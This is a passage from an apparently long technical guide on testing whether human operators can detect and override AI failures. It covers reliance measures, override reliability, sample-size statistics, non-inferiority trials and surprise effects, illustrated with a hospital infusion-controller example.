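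Benk and Miller tested members of the public on word puzzles, and measured their threshold for judging that a theme was present, not for accepting advice. Still, a shift of the same size could matter a great deal on the ward. If a new display raised the nurses' threshold for overriding by 0.34, they would override 83% of the wrong doses and 2.4% of the right ones. Accuracy would rise from 94.9% to 97.3%, but the loss at 100 to 1 would also rise, from 249 to about 370. A hospital that measured only accuracy would conclude that the new display was safer.

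### Measures of appropriate reliance

When a person first makes a decision alone and then sees the AI's advice, testers can also measure how the advice changed that decision. Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures for this in 2023, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the formulas. In words, they are:

relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases where the person switched from a wrong decision to the AI's correct advice ÷ all cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right

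relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases where the person kept a correct decision despite wrong advice ÷ all cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

A low RAIR means that people reject good advice, and a low RSR means that they give in to bad advice. Testers need both because a change that raises one can lower the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw example-based explanations had a higher RAIR than people who saw explanations based on features of the case, but a lower RSR than people who saw no explanation. A developer who reported only RAIR could present the example-based explanations as a clear success.

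In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) combined more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis and fake video detection. When people disagreed with the AI and the AI was wrong, they kept their own correct decision 80% of the time. But when the AI was right, they adopted its advice only 34% of the time and kept their own decision the other 66%, so much of their resistance to bad advice came from resisting advice in general. If following correct advice counts as a hit and following wrong advice as a false alarm, these averages give a d′ of only about 0.4.

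Berger and colleagues proposed that the person and the AI should judge each case independently, with a second person deciding when they disagree. This method was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, but about 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. Average accuracy improved because the AI was right 77% of the time. At that rate, the benefit would disappear if accepting a wrong output did more than about three times as much harm as rejecting a right one. Finding a second person also takes time, so the method is better suited to diagnosis than to an infusion pump.

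RAIR and RSR leave out every case in which the person's first decision matched the AI's because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or agreed with it independently. That is reasonable for studying reliance, but it is a serious gap for safety because it excludes the cases where the operator and the AI make the same mistake.

Suppose that in 8 of the 20 wrong dose changes, the nurse would have chosen the same wrong dose after seeing the same false reading. In the other 12, the nurse's first decision is right, and the nurse sticks to it 11 times. RSR is 11 out of 12, or 92%. If nobody corrects the other 8, override effectiveness is 11 out of 20, or 55%. RSR can help explain a result, but it can't replace override effectiveness as a pass mark. Measuring RSR also requires asking for a first decision, which changes the job of someone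 who normally watches the AI act and steps in only when necessary.

Some researchers classify all eight combinations of right and wrong first decisions, advice and final decisions, including cases where the person and the AI are both wrong. Raees and Papangelis call this the "dominance view" and found it in only two of their 22 studies. Twenty of the studies used novices, often in tasks unrelated to their work, so a hospital should be very careful about using a typical score from this research as its threshold.

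### Separating too much trust from misplaced trust

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, divide the loss between following the AI too often or too rarely and following it in the wrong cases. They define the reliance level as the probability that a person chooses the AI's recommendation when it differs from the person's own. They then compare four scores:

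- the baseline, which is the better of always following the AI and always following the person
- the benchmark, which is the score of an ideal decision-maker who uses all the available information to choose between the two recommendations in each case
- the score of an ideal decision-maker who has to follow the AI as often as the real people did
- the score that the real people achieved

Suppose these scores are 80, 90, 89 and 82 correct decisions out of 100. The most that people could gain by combining their judgement with the AI's is 90 − 80 = 10. The two losses are:

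reliance loss = (90 − 89) ÷ 10 = 10%

discrimination loss = (89 − 82) ÷ 10 = 70%

People in this example follow the AI about as often as they should, but in the wrong cases. Persuading them to trust it either more or less would add at most one correct decision, while helping them recognise when the AI is wrong could add seven.

Guo and colleagues found this pattern when they reanalysed an experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI. The original researchers had suspected that explanations failed to help because people relied on the AI too much. People did follow it too often, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from their judgement.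 The experiment was therefore poorly suited to testing whether people could improve on the AI.

The scores don't have to count every error equally, so a hospital could use this method and weight a miss 100 times as heavily as a needless override. But the ideal decision-maker can only choose between the two recommendations, while a nurse can enter a third dose. The percentages also become unstable when the benchmark is barely above the baseline, because both losses are divided by a number close to zero.

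In a 2026 experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the AI presented its advice. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. For an operator whose job is to stop AI failures, the 37.7% rate of overriding wrong advice matters far more than the small gain in overall reliance.

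### What happened when a heart-sound AI got worse

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether physicians would notice an AI deteriorating. In the randomised trial, 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, then set its recommendations to be correct in 90%, 60%, 50% and finally 0% of cases over four blocks of ten recordings.

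Half the participants saw the recommendation before classifying the sound. The others had to classify it themselves first, and could change their answer after seeing the recommendation. The second procedure is a form of "cognitive forcing", which aims to make people think before they accept advice.

Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the second, third and fourth blocks, participants did better than the AI but worse than people had done before seeing its recommendations. Participants who classified the sound first did no better overall, and in the last block they scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. Only 12.5% of all participants reported noticing the decline unprompted, and only 37.5% did so when the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed.

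Accuracy alone does not distinguish missed overrides from needless ones in these results. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants could be correct only by overriding the AI. Their 58% accuracy was therefore also their override effectiveness, and they missed 42% of the failures. In the first block, the AI was wrong in one case in ten. Missed overrides could therefore cause errors in at most 10% of cases, but participants made errors in almost 19%, so they must have rejected at least 9% of the AI's correct recommendations.

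The people who classified the sounds before seeing the AI's advice stayed about as accurate in those first judgements, but they became less confident. Their confidence fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the 96% figure led participants to doubt themselves rather than the system. If that is right, telling operators how accurate an AI is could make them worse at noticing when it stops being accurate.

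The trial can't show how often physicians miss AI failures in general. Real systems rarely fall from 90% to 0% accuracy within 40 cases, and physicians normally have other information about the patient. The blocks always came in the same order, and in the last one the researchers also paired each sound with the picture from a different recording. They intended this as an extra sign that something was wrong, but it may also have confused participants.

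Schlicker and colleagues propose two tests of successful oversight: the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or they do no worse than the person alone. The first is a poor test of safety because it gets easier to pass as the AI gets worse. In the last block, a single correct answer would have been enough. The second is more useful as a minimum, since a hospital has little reason to buy a system that makes its physicians less accurate. But a physician's unaided performance may not be safe enough either, and both tests treat a missed heart murmur and a false alarm as equally serious. The tests should therefore supplement the limits on missed and needless overrides.

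### Rating what each intervention prevented

In flight tests, the number of interventions is a poor measure of how serious they were, because a pilot may take over to keep the aircraft from slightly exceeding a speed limit or from hitting the ground. The Pilot Intervention Rating Scale, which the former test pilot Joslin proposed in Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025), scores each intervention by the consequence it avoided.

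The evaluator follows a series of yes-or-no questions, as in the Cooper-Harper scale that test pilots use to rate how an aircraft handles. If the intervention avoided an emergency (danger to the aircraft or to people), the score is 5 or 6. If the flight was safe but could not have continued under normal procedures, the score is 3 or 4. If it could have continued normally, the score is 1 or 2. Within each pair, the intervention gets the lower score if the pilot used an existing procedure and the higher score if the pilot had to adapt or invent one.

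The score doesn't show whether the pilot was right to intervene. Defense Acquisition Magazine describes a separate step in which evaluators decide whether each intervention maintained or reduced safety margins. This can be difficult because they have to know what would have happened if the pilot had done nothing. In a simulator, they can find out by replaying the scenario without the intervention. They should also record what the pilot could have known at the time, because a needless override may still have been a sensible response to a misleading display. In that case, correcting the display is more important than correcting the pilot.

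In a preliminary study, Joslin applied the scale to 35 voluntary reports from pilots and others. The abstract, *Application of a Pilot Intervention Rating Scale to Aviation Safety Reporting System*, reports that most of the interventions prevented an emergency, but *Pilot Intervention Rating Scale*, Joslin's talk on the same study, describes a roughly even split between emergency and normal interventions. The reports were unverified, and none described the automation as AI. Joslin's rules give any intervention during take-off, departure, approach or landing a top-level score, even if the manoeuvre was minor.

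The scale is good for finding tasks in which an aircraft still depends on its pilot. It is less suitable as a pass mark because it doesn't score missed overrides, so a crew that never intervened would have no high scores, however many failures it missed. Testers also shouldn't average the scores or use them as measures of harm, because a 6 isn't six times as bad as a 1, and the difference between a 5 and a 6 reflects the procedure the pilot used rather than how much harm the pilot prevented.

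### Testing whether the override works

An operator who makes the right decision but can't carry it out can still score well on all of these measures. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means. A trial therefore has to test the override itself as well as the person using it.

The operator first needs the authority to override the controller. If hospital policy requires a nurse to call a doctor before stopping the controller, the trial should include that call and the wait for an answer. If managers question nurses about every cancelled dose, nurses in the trial should expect the same questions. Otherwise nurses may override more freely than they would on the ward.

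The controls have to work in the conditions where the operator will need them. A nurse may be wearing gloves, or the screen may have locked while the nurse was with another patient. Testers should also check whether someone can press the override button by accident, since that would be a needless override.

After an operator overrides the system, it has to stop. Pressing "stop" on a drug pump may cancel the next dose change while the pump continues to deliver the current dose. A software agent may stop answering the operator while a transaction it has already sent goes through. Testers should measure what happens at the pump or in the transaction record, because the message "AI stopped" may only confirm that the software received the command. They should repeat the test when the network is slow, when the AI is in the middle of an action and when several commands arrive together. Most of these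 checks need no human participants, so testers can run them thousands of times.

Even a small failure rate can raise the loss considerably. If the pump in the original example fails to carry out 5% of the nurses' commands, the 18 useful overrides fall to about 17 and the loss at 100 to 1 rises from 249 to 337, although the nurses made the same decisions.

Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, include the chance of failure in a mathematical model of when a person should take control from a machine. Taking over has a cost, such as the effort of switching attention, and an attempt succeeds with probability p. In simplified form, an attempt is worthwhile when:

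p × benefit of human control ≥ cost of taking over

If p falls from 1 to 0.5, the benefit has to be twice as large to justify an attempt. An operator who has learned that the stop button often fails may therefore wait for a more serious problem before trying it. Banik and Hovakimyan tested their method on a drone holding its altitude and leave measuring p for real operators to future work.

In their model, the machine cannot take back control unless the person agrees. That would be a sensible requirement for the infusion controller too. After a nurse stops the controller, the trial should continue long enough to show that it stays stopped, even after a restart or a new pressure reading, until the nurse turns it on again.

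## How many participants and trials are enough?

If 20 nurses each face one wrong dose and all 20 correct it in time, they score 100%. But a group whose true override effectiveness was only 85% would also score 100% in about one trial in 26. How much a trial can show depends on the number of AI failures in it, and a hospital can calculate the number it needs before recruiting anyone.

The simplest plan allows no misses. If the true success rate is R, the chance that n independent attempts all succeed is Rⁿ. At confidence level C, a system just below the threshold may pass with a probability of at most 1 − C, so:

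Rⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms gives the smallest number of attempts, rounded up:

n = log(1 − C) ÷ log(R)

For a 90% threshold and 95% confidence, log(0.05) ÷ log(0.90) is 28.4, so the trial needs 29 successes in a row.

| Required success rate | Successes in a row, 95% confidence | Successes in a row, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 21 |
| 90% | 29 | 44 |
| 95% | 59 | 90 |
| 99% | 299 | 459 |
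| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

At 95% confidence, the number of people needed is roughly three divided by the share of misses allowed. *Framework for Testing Human Factors and Type Approval* (Westerhuis, Stuiver and colleagues, 2021) suggests that 95% may be too low for driving systems, because it could let unsafe ones onto the road too easily, and that 99% or even 99.9% may be better. Raising the confidence level adds fewer people than raising the threshold. With a 90% threshold, moving from 95% to 99% confidence takes only 15 more.

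Engineers have long used this rule for equipment. *Heart Valve Component Fatigue Demonstration Testing* (2023) uses it to decide how many valve parts a manufacturer must test without a fracture. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) considers developers who have tuned a system to pass. The infusion controller's developer could do this by making the alarm so sensitive that nurses miss nothing, which is another reason to limit needless overrides in the same trial.

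### The carmakers' 20-driver test

The *Code of Practice for the Design and Evaluation of ADAS* (2009), from the European carmakers' association ACEA, covers advanced driver assistance systems. It allows three ways to give final proof of controllability: an expert panel, a test with ordinary drivers, or a direct recommendation from the development team. To pass the test, all 20 of 20 drivers must control the situation. This shows at least 85% controllability with 95% confidence. The Code accepts that as enough for class C2, although ISO 26262 defines the class at 90%.

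A system that exactly 90% of drivers could control would pass this test 12% of the time, so the confidence level at the class boundary is 88%. This may not matter much for ISO 26262 ratings, because the classes are about a factor of ten apart and a 15% failure rate is only 1.5 times a 10% rate. But if a hospital derived its 90% requirement from a risk limit and its nurses achieved only 85%, it would exceed that limit by 50%.

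Showing C1 would take 299 drivers without a single failure, and the Code considers that too much effort.

The stricter 29-person test often fails systems that are good enough. If 99% of drivers can control a system, all 29 will succeed only about 75% of the time (0.99²⁹), so a system good enough for C1 fails a test for C2 about one time in four. A system that 95% of drivers can control fails about 77% of the time. One unlucky driver can therefore add months of work for a developer, who will be tempted to look for faults in that driver's data. The acceptance criterion should state in advance which results testers may exclude, such as those from a simulator that crashed.

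### What experts can replace

Because of these numbers, carmakers commonly use expert judgement to decide between C1 and C2. The newer *Code of Practice for the Development of Automated Driving Functions* (Cao, Griffon and colleagues, 2021) lets developers base the final sign-off on tests with customers, expert assessment or both. Its chapter on controllability does not specify a number of participants.

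Expert assessment can be systematic. In *Expert-based controllability assessment of control transitions from automated to manual driving*, trained raters watch videos of drivers taking over and look for specific errors, such as changing lanes without checking the mirror. They then rate the takeover from 1 (perfect) to 10 (uncontrollable). Any error means at least a 4, and any danger to the driver or others means at least a 7. Raters judge the driver and vehicle together, so a takeover gets a bad rating if the car asks for help too late, even if the driver does everything possible. They are not allowed to give a worse rating for a collision that didn't happen but could have in heavier traffic.

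During the method's development, five raters first reached a weighted kappa of only 0.44 on 45 videos, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. After revisions to the method, two of them reached 0.88, but they rated the same videos again and used five broad categories instead of ten points. Three new raters then judged 66 takeovers and reached 0.67 on the five categories. On six of the 66, their scores differed by more than three points, which can be the difference between a minor error and real danger.

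These ratings give testers more information about each takeover than a record of whether the car crashed, but they don't reduce the number of drivers needed to find a rare problem. If 1% of drivers lose control, there is about a 51% chance that none of the 66 will, and then even perfect raters would see no loss of control. Experts who conclude that 99% of drivers can cope are relying on their knowledge of drivers and similar cars. That may be the best evidence available, but the criterion should present it as expert judgement, without a 95% confidence level.

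### Allowing some misses

A larger trial can allow a few misses and still reject a system whose true success rate is just below 90% at least 95% of the time. *Heart Valve Component Fatigue Demonstration Testing* gives 46 tests when one failure is allowed. This figure comes from adding the binomial probabilities of every passing result. With 46 attempts and a true success rate of 90%, the chance of no misses is 0.8% and the chance of exactly one is 4.0%, so the total chance of passing is just under 5%.

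| AI failures in the trial | Misses allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 95% | If it is 97% | If it is 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 23% | 41% | 75% |
| 46 | 1 | 32% | 60% | 92% |
| 61 | 2 | 41% | 72% | 98% |
| 103 | 5 | 59% | 91% | Over 99% |

All four plans protect patients equally well from a system just below the threshold, but the larger ones are much less likely to reject a good system. *Assurance for sample size determination in reliability demonstration testing* (2019) describes the same trade-off in terms of consumer's risk, the chance of accepting a bad product, and producer's risk, the chance of rejecting a good one. A hospital should set acceptable levels for both risks before the trial. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) plans tests of AI systems for the case where the true failure rate is about half the limit. With a limit of 10%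 misses and a true rate of 5%, a trial needs about 180 AI failures to have an 80% chance of passing.

Suppose the hospital chooses 61 AI failures, and its nurses correct 58 of them. The system fails even though their 95% success rate is well above the 90% threshold, because the exact lower limit, also known as the Clopper–Pearson limit, is only 87.8%. This limit is the true success rate at which nurses would correct 58 or more of the 61 only 5% of the time, so the hospital can't rule out an override effectiveness below 90%. With 59 corrections, the limit would be just over 90% and the system would pass.

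Some statisticians consider exact limits wastefully conservative. The blogger geo-ant, who works in a regulated industry, uses them anyway in *Sample Size Calculations for Binomial Distributions* because they lead to too many samples rather than too few, which is the safer error when a dose could be fatal.

### Why ten trials by one nurse aren't ten trials

All of these numbers assume independent attempts. Ten attempts by one nurse aren't independent, because a nurse who understands the display will probably catch most of the failures and one who misunderstands it may miss them all. Statisticians describe this with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is 0 if one person's results are no more alike than different people's and 1 if they are all the same. When each person makes m attempts, a rough estimate of the number of independent attempts they are worth is:

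effective number = total attempts ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

If ten nurses face ten failures each and ρ is 0.3, their 100 attempts provide about as much information as 27 independent ones, which is fewer than the simplest test of a 90% threshold requires. If ρ is 1, they provide only as much as ten, and even if every attempt succeeded, the test would show only that the success rate is at least 74%.

The same applies to much larger experiments. In *Revisiting Interactions of Multiple Driver States in Heterogenous Population and Cognitive Tasks* (2024), 42 people each completed 21 simulated drives, 882 in all. If ρ were 0.2, those drives would provide about as much information as 176 independent ones. The researchers sensibly based their sample size on the number of people rather than drives, and calculated that they needed at least 24 people.

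Repeated failures also become less surprising. Westerhuis and colleagues point out that testers can usually surprise a driver with a critical event only once, because the driver will be watching for the next one. In the experiment by George and colleagues, each driver met a silent failure in eight drives, which is useful for studying how people respond but can't give eight measurements of an unprepared driver. For an acceptance trial, the safest rule is to count only each operator's first AI failure, so a plan with 61 failures needs 61 nurses. Testers can still use later failures to find out why nurses miss them.

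Few experiments are this large. George and colleagues tested 24 people aged 23 to 36, all from one university, and warn that this limits how far the results generalise. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026), another study of silent failures in driving systems, had 48 participants. Even if every participant succeeded on the first failure, 24 people would demonstrate a success rate of at least 88% with 95% confidence, and 48 would demonstrate at least 94%. Usability tests of medical devices often have only 15 to 25 people from each main user group, according to a presentation for the National Academies. Samples of these sizes can be adequate for comparing displays or finding design faults, but they are too small for a developer to claim 99% success.

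The hospital also needs enough attempts for each kind of failure. If 61 nurses all face a slipped pressure sensor, the hospital can't tell from the trial how they would handle a wrong patient weight.

### A pass mark for time

The hospital can set a pass mark for time by requiring 95% confidence that at least 90% of nurses will get the dose back in the safe range within 90 seconds.

The same table shows how to decide whether the system passes. With 29 nurses, the slowest time must be within the limit. With 46, the second slowest time must be, and with 61, the third slowest. For example, if the limit is 90 seconds and the slowest three of 61 nurses take 140, 104 and 86 seconds, the system passes because the third slowest time is within the limit. A nurse who never reacts counts as slower than everyone who does.

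This method works whatever the shape of the distribution. If testers assume that times are lognormal, they may need fewer nurses, but the result then depends on whether the assumption holds for the slowest people, and a small trial provides the least data on them. Westerhuis and colleagues base their sample sizes on average scores, so those sample sizes wouldn't be enough to establish that few drivers respond too late.

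### No worse than current practice

A hospital can require that the new system be no worse than current practice by more than a set margin, rather than that it meet a fixed threshold. A trial that tests this is called a non-inferiority trial, and the margin is the largest loss the hospital will accept. The margin defines how large a difference should cause concern, which O'Hara found missing from comparisons between control rooms.

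In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported breast cancer screening or to standard reading by two radiologists (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). After exclusions, the groups had 53,043 and 52,872 women, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. The AI determined whether one or two radiologists would read each scan and helped them find suspicious areas.

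The primary outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening and the next one, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. A higher rate would suggest that the radiologists and the AI were missing dangerous cancers. The protocol set the margin at 20%, so the AI group's rate could be at most 1.20 times the other group's.

The AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women and the control group had 1.76, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial met its criterion because the whole confidence interval was below 1.20. It did not show that AI reduced interval cancers, because the confidence interval also includes 1. Radiologists with AI detected more of the cancers at screening (80.5% against 73.8%), and specificity, the share of women without cancer whom they correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

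With a margin of 15%, the same data would have failed the non-inferiority test, so researchers have to fix the margin before they see the results. A non-inferiority trial also prevents the common mistake of concluding that two systems are equally safe because the difference between them is not significant. If the trial had been a tenth of the size with the same ratio, the interval would have run from about 0.34 to 2.25. The difference would still not have been significant, but the trial would not have ruled out that AI more than doubled interval cancers.

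A margin is easier to judge as a number of people. Twenty per cent of 1.76 per 1,000 is about 0.35 per 1,000, or 35 more interval cancers for every 100,000 women. Whether that is acceptable depends on what patients get in return, such as earlier detection of other cancers or radiologists with time for other work. It also depends on how safe current practice is, because nearly matching unsafe practice doesn't make a system acceptable.

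A hospital with a risk limit can derive the margin from it. If nurses adjusting doses by hand injure 0.8 patients per 10,000 patient-days and the limit is 1 per 10,000, the largest defensible margin is 1 ÷ 0.8 − 1, or 25%. The hospital should also compare later versions with the manual rate or the limit. If the injury rate rose by 20% with each of three successive versions, it would end up 73% higher, even though each version was within the 25% margin of the one before.

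More tests are needed when a system's true performance is closer to the lowest acceptable value. Westerhuis and colleagues recommend non-inferiority tests for approving driving systems. They calculate that if the true average score is 0.2 standard deviations above the lowest acceptable value, approval requires 156 to 397 tests, depending on the error rates. Halving the gap to 0.1 requires about four times as many, 620 to 1,580.

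### Several criteria at once

A hospital may require the system to meet separate limits for missed overrides, needless overrides, time and workload. If the system must meet all of them, the hospital can test each at 95% confidence without correcting for multiple tests. A system that narrowly fails to meet one limit has at most a 5% chance of passing that test, and so at most a 5% chance of passing them all.

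Requiring a system to pass every test makes a good system more likely to be rejected. If a system has a 90% chance of passing each of four independent tests, it has only a 66% chance of passing them all. To raise that to 90%, the hospital has to make each trial large enough that the system has about a 97% chance of passing it.

If passing any one of the four tests were enough, a system just below all four thresholds would be accepted about 19% of the time. A developer who measures four things and reports only the best result is in effect using this rule.

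The earlier example required nurses to correct at least 95% of wrong doses and override at most 1% of right ones. Testing these limits would take 59 wrong doses, all corrected, and 299 right doses, none overridden. Right doses are easier to supply because a nurse can see many of them in a shift, although decisions by the same nurse are again not independent.

### Stopping early

Suppose a hospital plans to test 29 nurses and one of them misses the failure. One miss among 46 nurses would also be acceptable, so the hospital recruits 17 more. After a second miss, it extends the test to 61 nurses. Each plan is valid if the hospital chooses it in advance, but switching plans after each miss gives a system with a true detection rate of 90% a 9% chance of passing, almost twice what the hospital intended.

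Repeating a failed trial has a similar effect. If a developer gets three attempts at the 29-nurse test without improving the system, a system at 90% has a 13% chance of passing at least once. This is another reason for the infusion criterion to require a correction before any repeat.

A hospital can stop a trial early if it plans for this in advance. For example, it could accept the system if 36 nurses are tested without a miss. If exactly one of the 36 misses, it tests another 12 and accepts only if all of them succeed. A system at 90% then passes just under 5% of the time, and one at 99% passes 92% of the time, the same as in the 46-nurse plan. The trial of the better system needs 39 nurses on average. The hospital can also stop once the system has failed, without adjusting the plan, because doing so can't cause it to accept a bad system.

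### Using evidence from earlier trials

Developers usually have some evidence before a trial, which may come from testing a previous version or a similar display. Bayesian methods use this evidence to set a prior, which gives the probability of each possible success rate before the trial, and then update the prior with the trial results. *Assurance for sample size determination in reliability demonstration testing* calls tests that use past observations this way "assurance tests".

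If the hospital initially considers every success rate equally likely, it needs 28 successes in a row to become 95% sure that the true rate is above 90%, one fewer than the ordinary test requires. If nurses corrected 38 of 40 failures with the previous controller, the hospital needs only 20 new successes in a row when it gives those results full weight, and 25 when it gives them half weight.

Deciding how much weight to give the earlier results is difficult. A new controller may fail less often but in ways that are harder to see. If the old results are irrelevant and the true rate is 90%, the 20-nurse plan accepts the system 12% of the time, the same as the carmakers' test. The hospital should set the weight before the trial and calculate how often the plan would accept a bad system. It also makes sense to give little weight to evidence from before a major change in the AI, the display or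 the staff.

Bayesian planning can also show whether a trial is worth running. *Bayesian Power and Sample Size Calculations for Bayes Factors* (2025) shows how to choose a sample size for pass-or-fail data that gives the trial a good chance of producing strong evidence. It measures evidence with the Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the results.

### What simulation can add

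A simulator lets testers safely show every participant the same dangerous failure, but the tests still need human participants. Replacing them with a computer model of a nurse or driver would make thousands of trials easy, but the model would be least reliable for the rare, slow responses that matter most. To check a model's prediction that 99% of drivers will succeed, testers would still need 299 drivers, as many as they would need without the model. Running the model a million times would estimate its average very precisely but would not correct any mistake in its assumptions.

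Computer simulation is more useful for testing the machine. Testers can run the controller through thousands of sensor faults to find the ones that leave nurses the least time, then use those in the human trial. They can also use measured response times to calculate how many corrections would be late if the drug acted faster. Regulators still have to decide whether to trust the simulation, and the regulation on driver control assistance systems published on EUR-Lex includes an annex on assessing the credibility of such tools.

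Simulation can also make a very high target testable by dividing it between people and machinery. Suppose a hospital needs to stop 99.9% of AI failures. If nurses catch 90% and an automatic limiter stops 99% of the rest, 0.1% get through. Testing each part at 97.5% confidence gives at least 95% confidence in both conclusions together. This takes 36 nurses and 368 limiter tests without a miss, instead of 2,995 nurses. The limiter tests have to use the kinds of failure that nurses miss.

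## Will the trial's result hold in operation?

Suppose 59 of the 61 nurses in the infusion trial correct the dose in time, and the system passes. The hospital now has good evidence about how such nurses perform in the trial. Whether they will do as well on the ward depends on how closely the trial resembles it, and adding more nurses to the same trial would not settle that question. The biggest difference is usually that people in a trial expect something to go wrong.

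### When people know a failure is coming

The same problem arises in airline training. Pilots regularly practise emergencies in a simulator, often in the same form each time, so they may learn how to respond to an emergency without learning how to recognise it. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested 18 airline pilots on a stall, wind shear close to the ground and an engine failure on take-off. The pilots faced each emergency both in the form they knew from training and in a less predictable form, as they might on a real flight. They responded appropriately and in much the same way to the familiar form, but when the form was unfamiliar they took longer, responded less appropriately and differed widely from one another.

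Casner, Geven and Williams did not report checking whether the pilots were surprised. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) made this check in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*. Twenty airline pilots practised recovering from eight upsets, then faced the same stall twice, once announced and once unannounced. Half faced the unannounced stall first.

To surprise the pilots, the researchers told them that the stall exercises were over and that a new part of the study, on spatial disorientation, had begun. Just as the stall started, they asked each pilot to rate any motion sickness on a scale next to the throttles, which drew the pilot's eyes away from the instruments. Every pilot said the stall had been unexpected. They rated their surprise at 8.4 out of 10 on average, compared with 1.4 for the announced stall.

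| | Announced stall | Surprise stall |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to respond | 2.0 s | 4.1 s |
| Began by pushing the nose down, as the procedure requires | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Disengaged the automatic throttle early | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Kept enough nose-down control to avoid further stall warnings | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Used nose-down trim | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

The same pilots would have scored 80% in one condition and 30% in the other if the pass mark had been lowering the nose first, but 100% in both if it had been a safe recovery. Every pilot recovered without a dramatic loss of height or excessive speed. Results from a trial with announced failures can therefore be a very poor guide to how operators will respond in operation but still a good guide to the outcome, provided the operators have time to spare.

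Some of the delay probably came from the distraction rather than the surprise. That matters for a theory of surprise, but much less for an acceptance trial, because nurses also look away from their screens. How the result applies to other pilots is less clear. The pilots in the study had practised the recovery minutes earlier, which should have helped them. But the practice was short, and Landman and colleagues could not rule out that fully trained pilots would be less affected by surprise.

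A sudden alarm can also startle people. Startle is a reflex triggered by something sudden and intense, whereas surprise comes from a mismatch between what someone expects and what happens. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* (Diarra, Marchitto and colleagues, 2023) reports that startle disrupts simple movements for about three seconds and complex ones for up to ten, and can impair thinking for 30 to 60 seconds. The nurse in the infusion example has only 70 seconds to recognise the problem and correct the setting, so the trial should use the ward's real alarm at its real volume. But it shouldn't rely on alarms alone, since the review cites 902 voluntary US aviation reports that mentioned surprise between 1994 and 2013, and only 134 that mentioned startle.

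The hospital can't hide the trial from nurses and needs their consent, but it can avoid telling them which failure to expect or when. It can also give them a real second task, such as commenting on a new display, and explain the full purpose afterwards. Nurses should not start the scenarios themselves by pressing a "ready" button. TNO (2022), the Dutch research organisation, raised a similar concern about pilots who practise stalls at their own pace, when real stalls happen at moments they don't choose. Testers should also ask each nurse afterwards whether the failure was a surprise. If most say they were waiting for it, the trial was easier than their normal work.

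### Rare failures and long watches

Even people who don't know what to expect look harder if failures are common. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand that moved in small steps and occasionally jumped twice as far. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second.

Rarity has a larger effect than time in some experiments. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people searched pictures for a target object. They missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in 100 did. Radiologists showed a similar effect in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013). They missed 30% of the cancers in test mammograms mixed into the normal workload of a breast-screening centre, where cancer is rare,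 but 12% when they read the same cases in a session where half the patients had cancer.

The trial's result may not hold if wrong outputs are rarer in operation. According to signal detection theory, a given degree of suspicion is then more likely to be a false alarm, so a sensible operator waits for stronger evidence before overriding. Suppose one dose change in 100 is wrong in the trial, and one in 5,000 on the ward. With the d′ of 2.93 from the earlier example, the best threshold rises by ln(50) ÷ 2.93, or about 1.34 standard deviations. Nurses who made only a third of that adjustment would catch 80% of the wrong doses instead of 90%, and would override 1.8% of the right ones instead of 5%. They would be just as good at telling right doses from wrong ones, but the harm from missed overrides would be twice the limit.

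A hospital can't avoid the problem by running the trial at the natural failure rate. If the controller fails once per 100 patient-days, a nurse looking after two patients for 12 hours would meet one failure in about 100 shifts, so 61 nurses would need about 6,100 shifts. As a compromise, the hospital can put the failure in one of three simulated shifts, chosen at random for each nurse, and have the nurse stop after that shift. This takes 122 shifts on average, and nurses can't assume that a quiet shift must end with an emergency, although failures in the trial are still about 50 times as common as on the ward.

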